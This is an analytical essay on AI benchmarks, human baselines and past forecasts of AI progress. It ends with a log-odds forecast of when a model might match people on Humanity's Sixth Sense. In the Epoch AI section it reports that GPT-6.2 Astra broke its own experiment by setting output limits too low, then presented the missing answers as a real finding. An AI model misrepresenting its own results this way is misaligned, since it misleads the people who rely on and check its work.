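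Models make mistakes with business documents even when they don't have to click on anything. AA-AnalystAgent tests them with questions about real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra got 62.5% of the questions right on all five attempts. Its accuracy on a single attempt could be as high as 91% if all the questions are equally hard for it, because 0.91⁵ is about 0.625. Again there is no human score. An analyst would also make mistakes, but would be less likely to give a different total each time.

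### Medical diagnosis

Microsoft's study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, did score people on the same cases. It appeared in the journal Science in October. The system runs several AI agents that act out a medical consultation. They start from a patient's first complaint, ask questions, order tests and discuss what the diagnosis might be. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the results:

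| Cases | MAI-DxO | General doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency department cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The doctors worked alone and could consult reference materials. The journal's cases are unusually difficult, which helps explain why generalists got most of them wrong. On the emergency cases, which are closer to ordinary practice, the system still led by 34 points, compared with 47 on the journal's cases.

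This is strong evidence that the system diagnoses simulated cases better than a general doctor working alone, but it doesn't show that AI is better than specialists or teams of doctors. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report, points out that complex cases usually go to these specialists or teams, and that Microsoft tested neither.

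The conditions also affected how well the doctors did. Microsoft published an earlier version of the study in 2025 using 304 of the journal's cases. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports that the 21 doctors in that version scored 19.9%. They weren't allowed to use search engines or textbooks or to ask colleagues. The later score of 36.1% is nearly twice as high. Some of the difference could be due to different doctors, but access to reference materials probably explains much of it. Letting the doctors consult a specialist might have raised the score further.

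Most of the system's accuracy came from the underlying model. GPT-5 with a short prompt scored 78.9% on the hard cases, at an estimated $8,400 per case. Having the agents work together added about four points and reduced the estimated cost by about $3,000. It helped weaker models much more, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash from 46.4% to nearly 69%.

The journal's cases and their diagnoses had been published, so they may have been in the training data. The emergency cases are much less likely to have been, because they came from a hospital database that researchers have to apply to use. MAI-DxO did almost as well on the emergency cases, so memorization probably doesn't explain most of its lead.

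The agents worked through the cases in text. When they ordered a scan, they seem to have received a written description of the findings instead of the image, so someone else had already interpreted it. An agent that reads about a small shadow on the left lung doesn't have to find the shadow or judge whether it matters. The study therefore supports the claim that AI surpasses general doctors at reasoning from medical text, but provides very little evidence about whether it can read a scan.

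A fair comparison with radiologists would give both sides the same scans and patient histories and the time a radiologist normally has. Gemini 4 Carbon did best of the models tested on MKA's healthcare tasks, which include some clinical scans, but that result doesn't compare it with radiologists. Models still miss things in everyday photographs that most adults notice, so their success at diagnosis is a weak reason to expect them to match radiologists.

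Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with patients in a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients who consent will use the system alongside their normal care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions.

### Whole jobs at one organisation

All these tests use tasks that someone prepared for a model. The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI helped create in 2025, instead uses real freelance projects and measures how often AI agents complete them to an acceptable standard. The best agent tested, Manus, did so for 2.5% of the projects. About 46% of the failed submissions were below the quality a client would accept, and about 36% were incomplete or had unusable files, such as videos that stopped too early. Freelancers had done the same projects for pay, so people were far ahead, but the models in that test are now well out of date.

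Epoch AI, the group behind the ECI, has tested much newer models on its own work. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first full round, in October. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and planning research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

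Epoch AI graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees, with 100% meaning that it could safely hand over the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%. It stresses that this doesn't put them 65% of the way to automating the work, since the models may have met only the easier requirements. Epoch AI would have rejected each of these pieces of work, or sent it back for changes, if an employee had submitted it.

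The second round, in November, included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher, although their ECI scores are about the same. Models with nearly the same general score can therefore differ a lot in how useful they are to a particular employer.

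Many of the failures came from poor judgement. In October, Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics to learn from but produced a chart with far too much on it. A designer at Epoch AI given the same task made a clean, simple one.

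In the November round, models also tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempt and have trouble identifying the most important results. They preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference may be especially hard to fix with more time, because a model that can't identify the better of two charts has little to guide its revisions.

No model met the standard on any task, partly because of how Epoch AI chose the tasks. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, so Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task and now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing tasks that models can do, the remaining ones will always make AI look unready.

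The test also has only 11 tasks, and models get one attempt at each, so a single bad run can noticeably lower a model's average. Epoch AI chose the tasks, wrote the standards and did the grading, and its work is unusual. Models might meet a company's standards far more often if it mostly processes invoices, and less often if it is an architecture firm.

People did some of the same work, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. But employees can usually ask questions and revise a draft after comments, while the models had a single attempt with no help. A new employee might also score below 100% under those conditions. The results are good evidence that Epoch AI still needs someone to check the models' work on these tasks, but weaker evidence about whether a model's first draft is worse than a new employee's.

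## How other forecasts of AI progress turned out

In forecasts of AI progress that have come due since 2021, forecasters mostly underestimated how fast models would improve at text and mathematics, sometimes by a wide margin. It is much harder to find a pattern for images, because few people made checkable forecasts about them.

Three groups made numerical predictions about specific tests. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group offered prizes to professional forecasters for predicting the best scores on four benchmarks. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people. Some were experts in fields such as AI, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a strong forecasting record. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey from the newsletter AI Digest. Epoch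 AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the survey.

| Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals, 2021 | MATH (competition problems), June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Professionals, 2021 | MMLU (exam questions), June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Professionals, 2021 | Something-Something V2 (video recognition), June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Professionals, 2021 | CIFAR-10 (images altered to mislead), June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% |
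| Superforecasters / experts, 2022 | The score models reached on QuALITY (long passages) | 20.1% / 43.5% chance | Happened |
| Superforecasters / experts, 2022 | The score models reached on MMLU | 7.2% / 25% chance | Happened |
| Superforecasters / experts, 2022 | The score models reached on MATH | 9.3% / 21.4% chance | Happened |
| Superforecasters / experts, 2022 | Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% / 8.6% chance | Happened |
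| AI Digest survey | OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| AI Digest survey | Cybench (hacking contests), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified (programming), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| AI Digest survey | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest survey | RE-Bench (AI research; human experts = 1), end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

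### Steinhardt's contest

The professionals expected the best MATH score to rise by about 6 points in under a year, from 6.9% to 12.7%, but it rose by 43 points. Both text results were outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals.

The size of the forecasting error on MATH was partly due to luck. Google published Minerva's score of 50.3% on the day the forecasts came due. If it had published a day later, the best score would still have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. They would soon have looked too pessimistic, though, because they expected only 21% in 2023 and 52% in 2025.

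Models beat the forecasts for both text and video recognition, though by only 2.3 points for video. They fell 3.8 points short on one vision benchmark, CIFAR-10. Both vision results were within the range the forecasters had thought possible. The CIFAR-10 test measures whether a model still recognises an object after someone has altered the picture to mislead it, so the shortfall is weak evidence about how well models recognise ordinary pictures.

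The contest's design may partly explain the forecasters' errors. The average payout was about $20 per question, and the contest's website, Hypermind, limited how uncertain a forecast could be. But Steinhardt also paid a group with a good track record about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026, with no such limit. Minerva reached 50.3% in 2022, which was around the 75th percentile of that group's forecast for 2026.

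Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023 and graded them in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*. The best MATH score, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast and GPT-4's MMLU score was at the 66th, both well within the range he expected. He judged that the Metaculus crowd had done about as well as he had or slightly better. According to a comment on *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, the crowd's median forecast for MMLU was 83%, about three points below GPT-4's score.

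The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH that year but were far off on MMLU again. In the summer of 2022, their median MMLU forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing models would already score 74.2%. He had also published his own forecast a month before theirs closed. He has not published a similar review of the two vision benchmarks, so the comparison between text and vision is based on one year's results.

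### The 2022 tournament

The experts gave all four AI results higher probabilities than the superforecasters did, but both groups put every result below 50%. Both groups came closest on QuALITY, the only test of reading long passages, where the experts' forecast of 43.5% was reasonable. They did worst on the Mathematical Olympiad.

Some superforecasters seem to have missed recent news. In the first stage of the tournament, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. Minerva came out at around the time they answered, and *AI Forecasting Two Years In* suggests that some may have run out of time to take it into account. They raised their forecasts in the second stage. Even so, their first answers show that they expected little progress over the next two years, and a model passed 55% in less than one year.

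The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain these errors. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed.

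By the time of the institute's report, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had come due. Across all 38, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, even though experts did better on AI. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions suited these rules because they were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, but assuming no change would have predicted MATH scores very poorly.

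The median of the group's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but the institute found no evidence that even the median beat trend extrapolation.

### Predictions for 2025

The AI Digest respondents predicted benchmark scores much more accurately. They were almost exactly right about FrontierMath and RE-Bench, too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on OSWorld and Cybench. They were forecasting only a year ahead, and they had just watched reasoning models improve very quickly. Some also answered after OpenAI had announced its o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%.

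The respondents also expected unusually fast progress. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. But those who did were no more accurate about the benchmarks than those who expected it later.

Of the five benchmarks, OSWorld depends most on images, since models usually work from screenshots. The best score at the time was 24.5%. The respondents expected it to rise by about 36 points, but it rose by 48. On Cybench, some wrongly expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. That forecast was more about what companies would publish than about what models could do.

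The survey respondents' largest error was on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the real one was about $6.4 billion. This explains only part of the error, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion. They also overestimated public concern, predicting that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

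Some forecasts about text and images can't be settled by a score. At the low end of one forecast, Planned Obsolescence predicted that by the end of 2026 AI could turn a one-paragraph prompt into a visual novel (a story game with pictures) with at least two hours of passable play. By the middle of that year, two AI models consulted on the question answered that this was probably true already, citing games on sale that their makers advertised as almost entirely AI-made. The forecaster suspected that most of those makers had done much more than write a one-paragraph prompt.

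### The later expert panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started LEAP, a three-year panel that asks the same experts and superforecasters for new forecasts over time (*Introducing LEAP*). One early question was whether, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics. The median expert gave AI a 60% chance of doing this, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts answered that round of questions in August and September 2025.

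OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, as Live Science reported that month. An event with a 60% forecast should happen more often than not, so the experts were not wrong to give that number. The timing is more revealing. If they thought the chance was the same every year, 60% over 15 years implies a chance p for each year of:

p = 1 − (1 − 0.6)^(1/15) ≈ 6%

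Experts who expected models to keep improving would have assigned an even lower probability to a solution in the first year. The solution came within about a year of the survey.

The outcome was similar for a spring 2026 question about the highest result by the end of the year on a stricter version of METR's time horizon, which requires an 80% success rate. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

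The panelists have raised their expectations since 2025. They rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters raised their ratings about twice as much, which makes sense if they started out too low.

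The panel's best-known forecast is a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defines as a system that outperforms nearly all professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The date assumes that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying this 80% by the 50% chance implied by a median date gives only about a 40% chance by 2050. The question is also about what other panelists will believe, which makes it easy to misreport. The institute corrected its own description of an earlier question after readers pointed out a similar problem.

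### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in California, has asked larger groups of researchers similar questions since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first survey, of 352 researchers. Their median dates included 2024 for translating languages, 2026 for writing a high-school essay and 2049 for writing a bestseller.

*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (Levermore 2023) compares the survey's predictions about narrow tasks with what AI could do by February 2023. The median forecasts got a Brier score of 0.21. This score is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so perfect forecasts score 0. The median forecasts did only slightly better than giving every event a 50% chance, which scores 0.25, though Levermore called the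 result fairly good.

Up to early 2023, the researchers had no strong bias towards expecting progress too late. Their score would have been worse (0.26) if they had expected each task to take 1.5 times as long, and worse still (0.29) if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner. However, GPT-4 came out a month after Levermore's cutoff, and deciding whether AI has achieved a task takes judgement. The essay task, for example, requires a history essay that would get a high grade, and GPT-4 scored about average on one writing exam and poorly on another.

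The 2023 survey reached 2,778 researchers and collected about 250 estimates for each of 39 tasks. A task counted as feasible when one of the best-funded labs could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. The published version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the researchers gave all but six tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. These included every task in translation, transcription, question answering and image recognition. Three of the six exceptions were writing a good machine-learning paper (19 years), proving theorems fit for top journals (22 years) and solving a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem (27 years), the last of which took AI about three years.

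Between 2022 and 2023 the expected date moved earlier for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year. The earlier preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, gives more detail for the respondents who named a date for each probability. The table shows how much shorter their expected wait for a 50% chance became, after trimming extreme answers:

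| Task | Reduction in wait (years) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Write a bestselling novel or story | 6.1 | 2.4 to 9.7 |
| Answer questions that have no settled answer | 5.0 | 1.1 to 8.9 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2.7 | 1.1 to 4.4 |
| Translate speech after learning from subtitled films | 2.7 | 0.8 to 4.6 |
| Translate text as well as a fluent amateur | 2.7 | −2.3 to 7.6 |
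| Make a video of a scene from a new angle | 1.9 | 0.2 to 3.7 |
| Recognise an object after seeing one picture of it | 1.2 | −2.3 to 4.7 |
| Sort pictures of unfamiliar objects into groups | 0.2 | −1.8 to 2.3 |

The second survey took place about 14 months after the first, so a researcher whose predicted date hadn't changed would have given a wait 1.2 years shorter. Allowing for that, ChatGPT and GPT-4 seem to have changed researchers' expectations a good deal for writing and open-ended questions, but hardly at all for recognising images. The intervals are wide enough that the real difference could be much smaller.

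Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks, and for 15 of them researchers surveyed after 2016 gave later dates than those surveyed in 2016. Researchers had apparently become more cautious about most of the tasks by 2022, before the rapid progress of the next few years.

The forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. Half the respondents gave a year for each of three probabilities, and the other half gave a probability for each of three dates. When they were asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34 years. That 17-year difference is larger than the change in the combined forecast between the two surveys, which were a year apart. The combined forecast moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047.

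Asking researchers about whole occupations instead of tasks produced an even larger gap, with a 50% date of 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that does every task better should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the difference. The occupations question may have made people think about particular jobs, since it first asked about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. Headlines that give 2047 as the date researchers expect report only the answer about tasks.

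### Musk, LeCun and other public figures

Predictions by well-known people are usually less precise. In April 2024, in an interview with Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, Elon Musk said that AI smarter than any one human would probably exist around the end of 2025, though he called this a guess. He gave no test for "smarter". AI probably already knew more facts than any person when he said this, but the ordinary meaning of "smarter" is closer to doing better than the best person at every intellectual task. AI clearly could not do that at the end of 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro, one of the best models at the time, was far behind ordinary adults on BabyVision's picture puzzles, so it is fair to count the prediction as wrong.

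Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, instead underestimated what models could learn from text. In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he gave the example of pushing a table with an object on it. Anyone knows that the object will move with the table. LeCun believed that no text explains this, so a model trained only on text would never learn it, however powerful it became.

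GPT-4 could answer such questions a year later. It also accepts images, but later models trained only on text answer them too, so LeCun's specific prediction was wrong. Models also answer versions with other objects and surfaces, so they can't just be repeating his example, even if it became famous enough to end up in the training data. His broader doubt, that text is a poor way to learn about the physical world, is harder to dismiss, since models still make mistakes about physical scenes, such as the one with the falling lightbulb. But the model that made that mistake had also trained on images, so the mistake doesn't show that text was the problem.

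*2025 in AI predictions* collects many more statements by public figures, and most of those about 2025 predicted more progress than occurred. This is partly a selection effect. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2060 has no reason to predict anything dramatic for 2025, so most of the people who did expected human-level AI soon.

Small differences in wording also decide whether a prediction can fail. The journalist Kevin Roose wrote that one or more companies would probably claim in 2026 or 2027, possibly sooner, that they had created AGI. A company could make that claim about a model that still fails at ordinary work, so Roose could be right even if AGI were decades away. He also made a stronger prediction, that people are losing their monopoly on human-level intelligence, and a company's announcement wouldn't be enough to confirm it.

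### Few independent questions

In the first table, models did clearly better than forecast on nine of the 13 questions, about as well on two and worse on two. These results are weaker evidence of a bias towards expecting too little progress than 13 independent results would be, because MATH and MMLU each appear twice and four of the questions are about mathematics. One advance can also raise scores on several tests at once, as reasoning models did for the Mathematical Olympiad and FrontierMath.

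The superforecasters' results in the tournament show how much this matters. If their four AI questions had been independent, and their probabilities correct, the chance of all four results would have been:

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

That is about 1 in 32,000, which would be very strong evidence that they underestimated AI. But if the results were as closely linked as possible, so that an Olympiad gold guaranteed the other three, the chance would be 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. For the experts, the same two assumptions give chances of 1 in 500 and 1 in 12. The right figure for each group is somewhere in between, and even the higher chances suggest that both groups expected too little progress.

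Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress less consistently than the contests suggest. The researchers' 2016 forecasts showed no clear bias by early 2023, and weak evidence suggests that Metaculus users expected slightly too much from AI in the years before Steinhardt's contest. Most of the large underestimates were about what language models could do from 2022 to 2025. Perhaps three or four developments, including Minerva, GPT-4 and reasoning models, explain nearly all of them.

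Only three of the 13 questions involve images. One concerns pictures altered to mislead a model, and another, OSWorld, also tests planning and the use of software. The third is an ordinary test of visual recognition, on which forecasters predicted a score 2.3 points too low. No one in these contests predicted how well models would read charts, count objects or follow a line through a tangle.

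## How much weight to give such forecasts

Past forecasting contests included very few forecasts about images, so a new one has to depend mostly on its own assumptions. Humanity's Sixth Sense is a good test case because people scored 93.1% on its everyday scenes and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%. The simplest trend predicts that a model will match people in February 2027, but other reasonable trends give dates from January 2027 to May 2030. With the assumptions set out below, the chance that a model matches people by the end of 2027 is about 40%.

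### Fixing the question

A forecast needs enough detail that people can't argue afterwards about whether it came true. For example, it needs to specify the grader and whether the model can use tools. When Guo and colleagues had three models grade Astra's answers, its score ranged from 50.8% to 54.2%. Tools raised its score by about five points on part of the benchmark.

A suitable question is whether, by 31 December 2027, Scale Labs' leaderboard will list a model that scores at least 93.1% on the 522 tasks, without tools and with the original grader. That threshold is the score of the human group, the 20 annotators in the paper. To match them, a model can fail at most 36 tasks, and Astra fails about 242.

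### From percentages to log-odds

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.0% and Astra 53.6%. OpenAI began a limited preview of Sol on 26 June, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), and released Astra 69 days later, on 3 September. A straight line through the two scores passes 100%, the highest possible score, in mid-January 2027.

Log-odds avoid this problem. If p is the share of tasks a model gets right, then:

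log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds of a score p are 0 at 50% and grow without limit as p approaches 100%. Going from 50% to 73% counts as much as going from 90% to 96%, because in both cases the ratio of right answers to wrong ones rises about 2.7-fold. The scale also fits the ECI's formula, which sets the log-odds of a score equal to α(C − D), so if a model's ability C rises steadily, its log-odds on any one benchmark do too.

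- GPT-5.6 Sol: ln(0.300 / 0.700) = −0.85
- GPT-6 Astra: ln(0.536 / 0.464) = 0.14
- People: ln(0.931 / 0.069) = 2.60

The step from Sol to Astra is 0.99, and the remaining distance is 2.46, or about two and a half more steps of that size. One more step would bring the score to 76%, a second to 89% and a third to 96%. At 69 days per step, the line reaches 93.1% after 171 days, on 21 February 2027.

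### How easily the date moves

The choice of models and release dates changes the answer a great deal:

| Line drawn through | Days between them | Step in log-odds | Reaches 93.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (general release) and GPT-6 Astra | 56 | 0.99 | January 2027 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (preview) and GPT-6 Astra | 69 | 0.99 | February 2027 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra | 86 | 0.79 | May 2027 |
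| Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4 Argon | 126 | 0.86 | September 2027 |
| GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon | 40 | 0.07 | May 2030 |

The first row uses the general release date of 9 July, which OpenAI announced in *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*. Fable 5 is a better starting point than Sol for a question about the best model from any company. It scored 34.5%, and Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* dates it to 9 June, 17 days before Sol's preview. Starting from Sol, which scored lower and came out later, makes progress look faster than it was.

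Argon is also a first check on the February date. The line from Sol's preview through Astra reaches 67% on 13 October, when ARC Prize tested Argon on its games. Argon scored 55.4%, according to Scale Labs. One release from another company doesn't refute the trend, but a miss of 12 points within six weeks is a good reason to prefer the slower lines. The last row also deserves little weight, because the 1.8-point gap between Astra and Argon could easily be chance.

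Astra's score has a margin of error of 4.1 points either way. A score of 57.7% would move the February date to 18 January, and a score of 49.5% would move it to 10 April. If Sol's score was also off by its full margin of 3.3 points, in the opposite direction, the range would widen to 1 January through 29 May. Errors that large in opposite directions are unlikely, since both models were tested on the same tasks.

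Mistakes in the benchmark could slow progress near the top. One question is what caused a pile of debris. Astra answered that an earthquake had toppled some gravestones, but the reference answer is that the picture doesn't show the cause. If 4% of the reference answers were wrong or arbitrary, a model with perfect vision would score about 96%. Replacing 1 − p with 0.96 − p in the formula raises the remaining distance from 2.5 steps to 3.2 and delays the February date by about seven weeks. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* predicts a similar "noise ceiling" on that exam.

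Extending a straight line through past scores also assumes that progress is roughly constant from month to month. No trend line drawn through the earlier ARC-AGI-3 scores predicted the jump from 7.8% to 99.9% in two months. A stall is just as possible. GPT-6 Sol scored only 1.2 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol on Humanity's Sixth Sense, and a forecaster who had only those two scores would have predicted decades of slow progress.

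### Tests built from failures

Even a correct forecast of a benchmark score can mislead people about AI in general, partly because of how researchers choose the questions. Researchers designed Humanity's Last Exam to measure what AI still couldn't do. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) gives early scores of 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8% for o1, at a time when chatbots scored above 90% on popular tests. Those low scores mainly showed that the researchers had succeeded in choosing questions AI couldn't yet answer.

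Building a test from questions a model got wrong can also exaggerate later progress. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, and a tester keeps only the 100 or so that it gets wrong. The model scores 0% on this new test, but if the tester asks the same questions again, it will get about 90% right without having improved. If it instead got the same questions wrong every time, it would still score 0%. Real tests fall between these two cases, so part of the first big gain on a test built from failures may be due to chance.

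But looking for surprising failures doesn't guarantee a large gap. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 elementary prompts, chosen partly for how shocking a failure would be. The top five models still got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across related versions of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so it is a weakness here too, though a far smaller one than on Humanity's Sixth Sense.

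Guo and colleagues dropped tasks on which reviewers disagreed, which probably raised the human score and may have widened people's lead over models. They don't report choosing tasks that models failed.

### Tests that developers train for

Once a benchmark becomes popular, its scores can improve faster than the skill it is meant to measure. The University of Sydney article compares this to cramming for an exam. Scale Labs lists Claude Opus 5 at 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a test of long programming tasks. But the best agent now completes 21.25% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, up from 2.5% in 2025. Someone who looked only at the programming test would overestimate how much remote work AI can do.

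Astra came out five weeks before Humanity's Sixth Sense, so OpenAI couldn't have used the published benchmark to guide its training. The dataset is now public, so developers of 2027 models could train on similar tasks or, deliberately or not, on these exact ones. This makes a score of 93.1% more likely but less informative. A better test of whether models see as well as people would be to give both a few hundred new tasks written by the same rules.

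### Who the people are

Many benchmarks have no human score. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmark papers, found a human baseline in 146 papers and none in 305.

The human baselines that exist are often small. *TASE* (2025), a language benchmark, uses three native speakers per language and calls the result a gold standard. If one of them scores 15 points lower on a bad day, the average falls by five. *NorEval* (2025), which tests models in Norwegian, reports that they slightly surpass people on one task, but the human score comes from only 50 examples. If people got about 90% right, chance alone could shift their score by eight points either way, so a slight lead would be very weak evidence that the models are better.

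Time limits also vary widely, from 60 seconds per question in HumanSightBench to 15 minutes in LongBench v2. How people are recruited and paid can affect their effort too. A colleague doing the researchers a favour may try more or less hard than a stranger who earns a bonus for each correct answer.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for reporting such details. It covers tests of chemistry and biology knowledge, but most of its questions apply equally well to image tests: how many people took part, what their qualifications were, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the models'. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with this standard. All three included some of the details, but often inconsistently, and a few were missing from every report. The reports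 came out before the standard, so their shortcomings reflect normal practice at the time rather than companies ignoring the rules.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a stricter test, comparing models with a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and work with the same instructions and tools as the models.

Humanity's Sixth Sense meets part of this. The annotators answered in the same way as the models, and a professional data-annotation company recruited and paid them. But Guo and colleagues don't report the annotators' time limit or level of education, and they give an error margin for every model's score but not for the human score. With one answer per task, that margin is about two points either way, so the February date could fall anywhere from 31 January to 21 March.

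The choice of people for the human baseline could matter more. Annotators who study pictures for a living may notice more than the average adult. If a representative group scored 88%, the line from Sol to Astra would reach the human score six weeks earlier.

### Who is making the forecast

Elorian, which created Humanity's Sixth Sense with Scale AI, has a commercial interest in the result. It published the benchmark on 8 October and released its own visual model, Glimpse, eight days later. Infobae's *Una startup lanzó una IA que mira varias veces la misma imagen* (2026) reports that Elorian's founder, Andrew Dai, wants to have the best model on every visual reasoning test next year. A large gap between people and rival models helps Elorian sell Glimpse, and closing that gap in 2027 would also help.

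A claim by Elorian to have matched people should therefore count for less than the same result from an independent tester. The scores may still be right, and other researchers can run the tasks themselves.

Some predictions are also too vague to be proved wrong. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing for Astra with those words. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and said that Astra likely marks its onset. Astra completes 20.83% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, which is hard to reconcile with "most". But this result doesn't disprove the claim, because OpenAI said only "likely" and "onset" and named no score or date that would prove it wrong.

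Sceptics can have interests too. Someone who has argued for years that models can't really see will find it embarrassing to change their mind, and an organisation that measures the gap between people and AI has less to do once the gap closes.

A good track record is better evidence of a forecaster's reliability than having no stake in the outcome. If one forecaster gave an event a 60% chance, another gave it 20%, and it happened, the first forecaster's weight relative to the second should triple. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning gold at the mathematics Olympiad and superforecasters gave it 2.3%, so the experts' relative weight should rise 3.7-fold on that question alone. Multiplying such ratios over several linked questions would exaggerate the difference. A record of forecasts about mathematics is also a weak guide to someone's judgement about images.

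### Trends or expert judgement

A trend's main advantage is that anyone can check it. Using one also limits how much hopes and fears influence the forecast, although the forecaster still chooses where the line starts. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament did not beat simple extrapolation, and test designers have often misjudged how long their tests would stay hard. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* notes that models gained 30 points on Humanity's Last Exam in a year, and that models score near the maximum within months on tests meant to last for years.

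Extrapolating a trend is hardest to justify when there is little data. Epoch AI compared eight curves for AI progress, fitting each to at least four or five points before testing its predictions, and several still predicted about equally well. The line from Sol to Astra has only two points. Epoch AI also warns that more frequent releases can look like faster progress, which is a problem for any forecast that counts steps from one model to the next.

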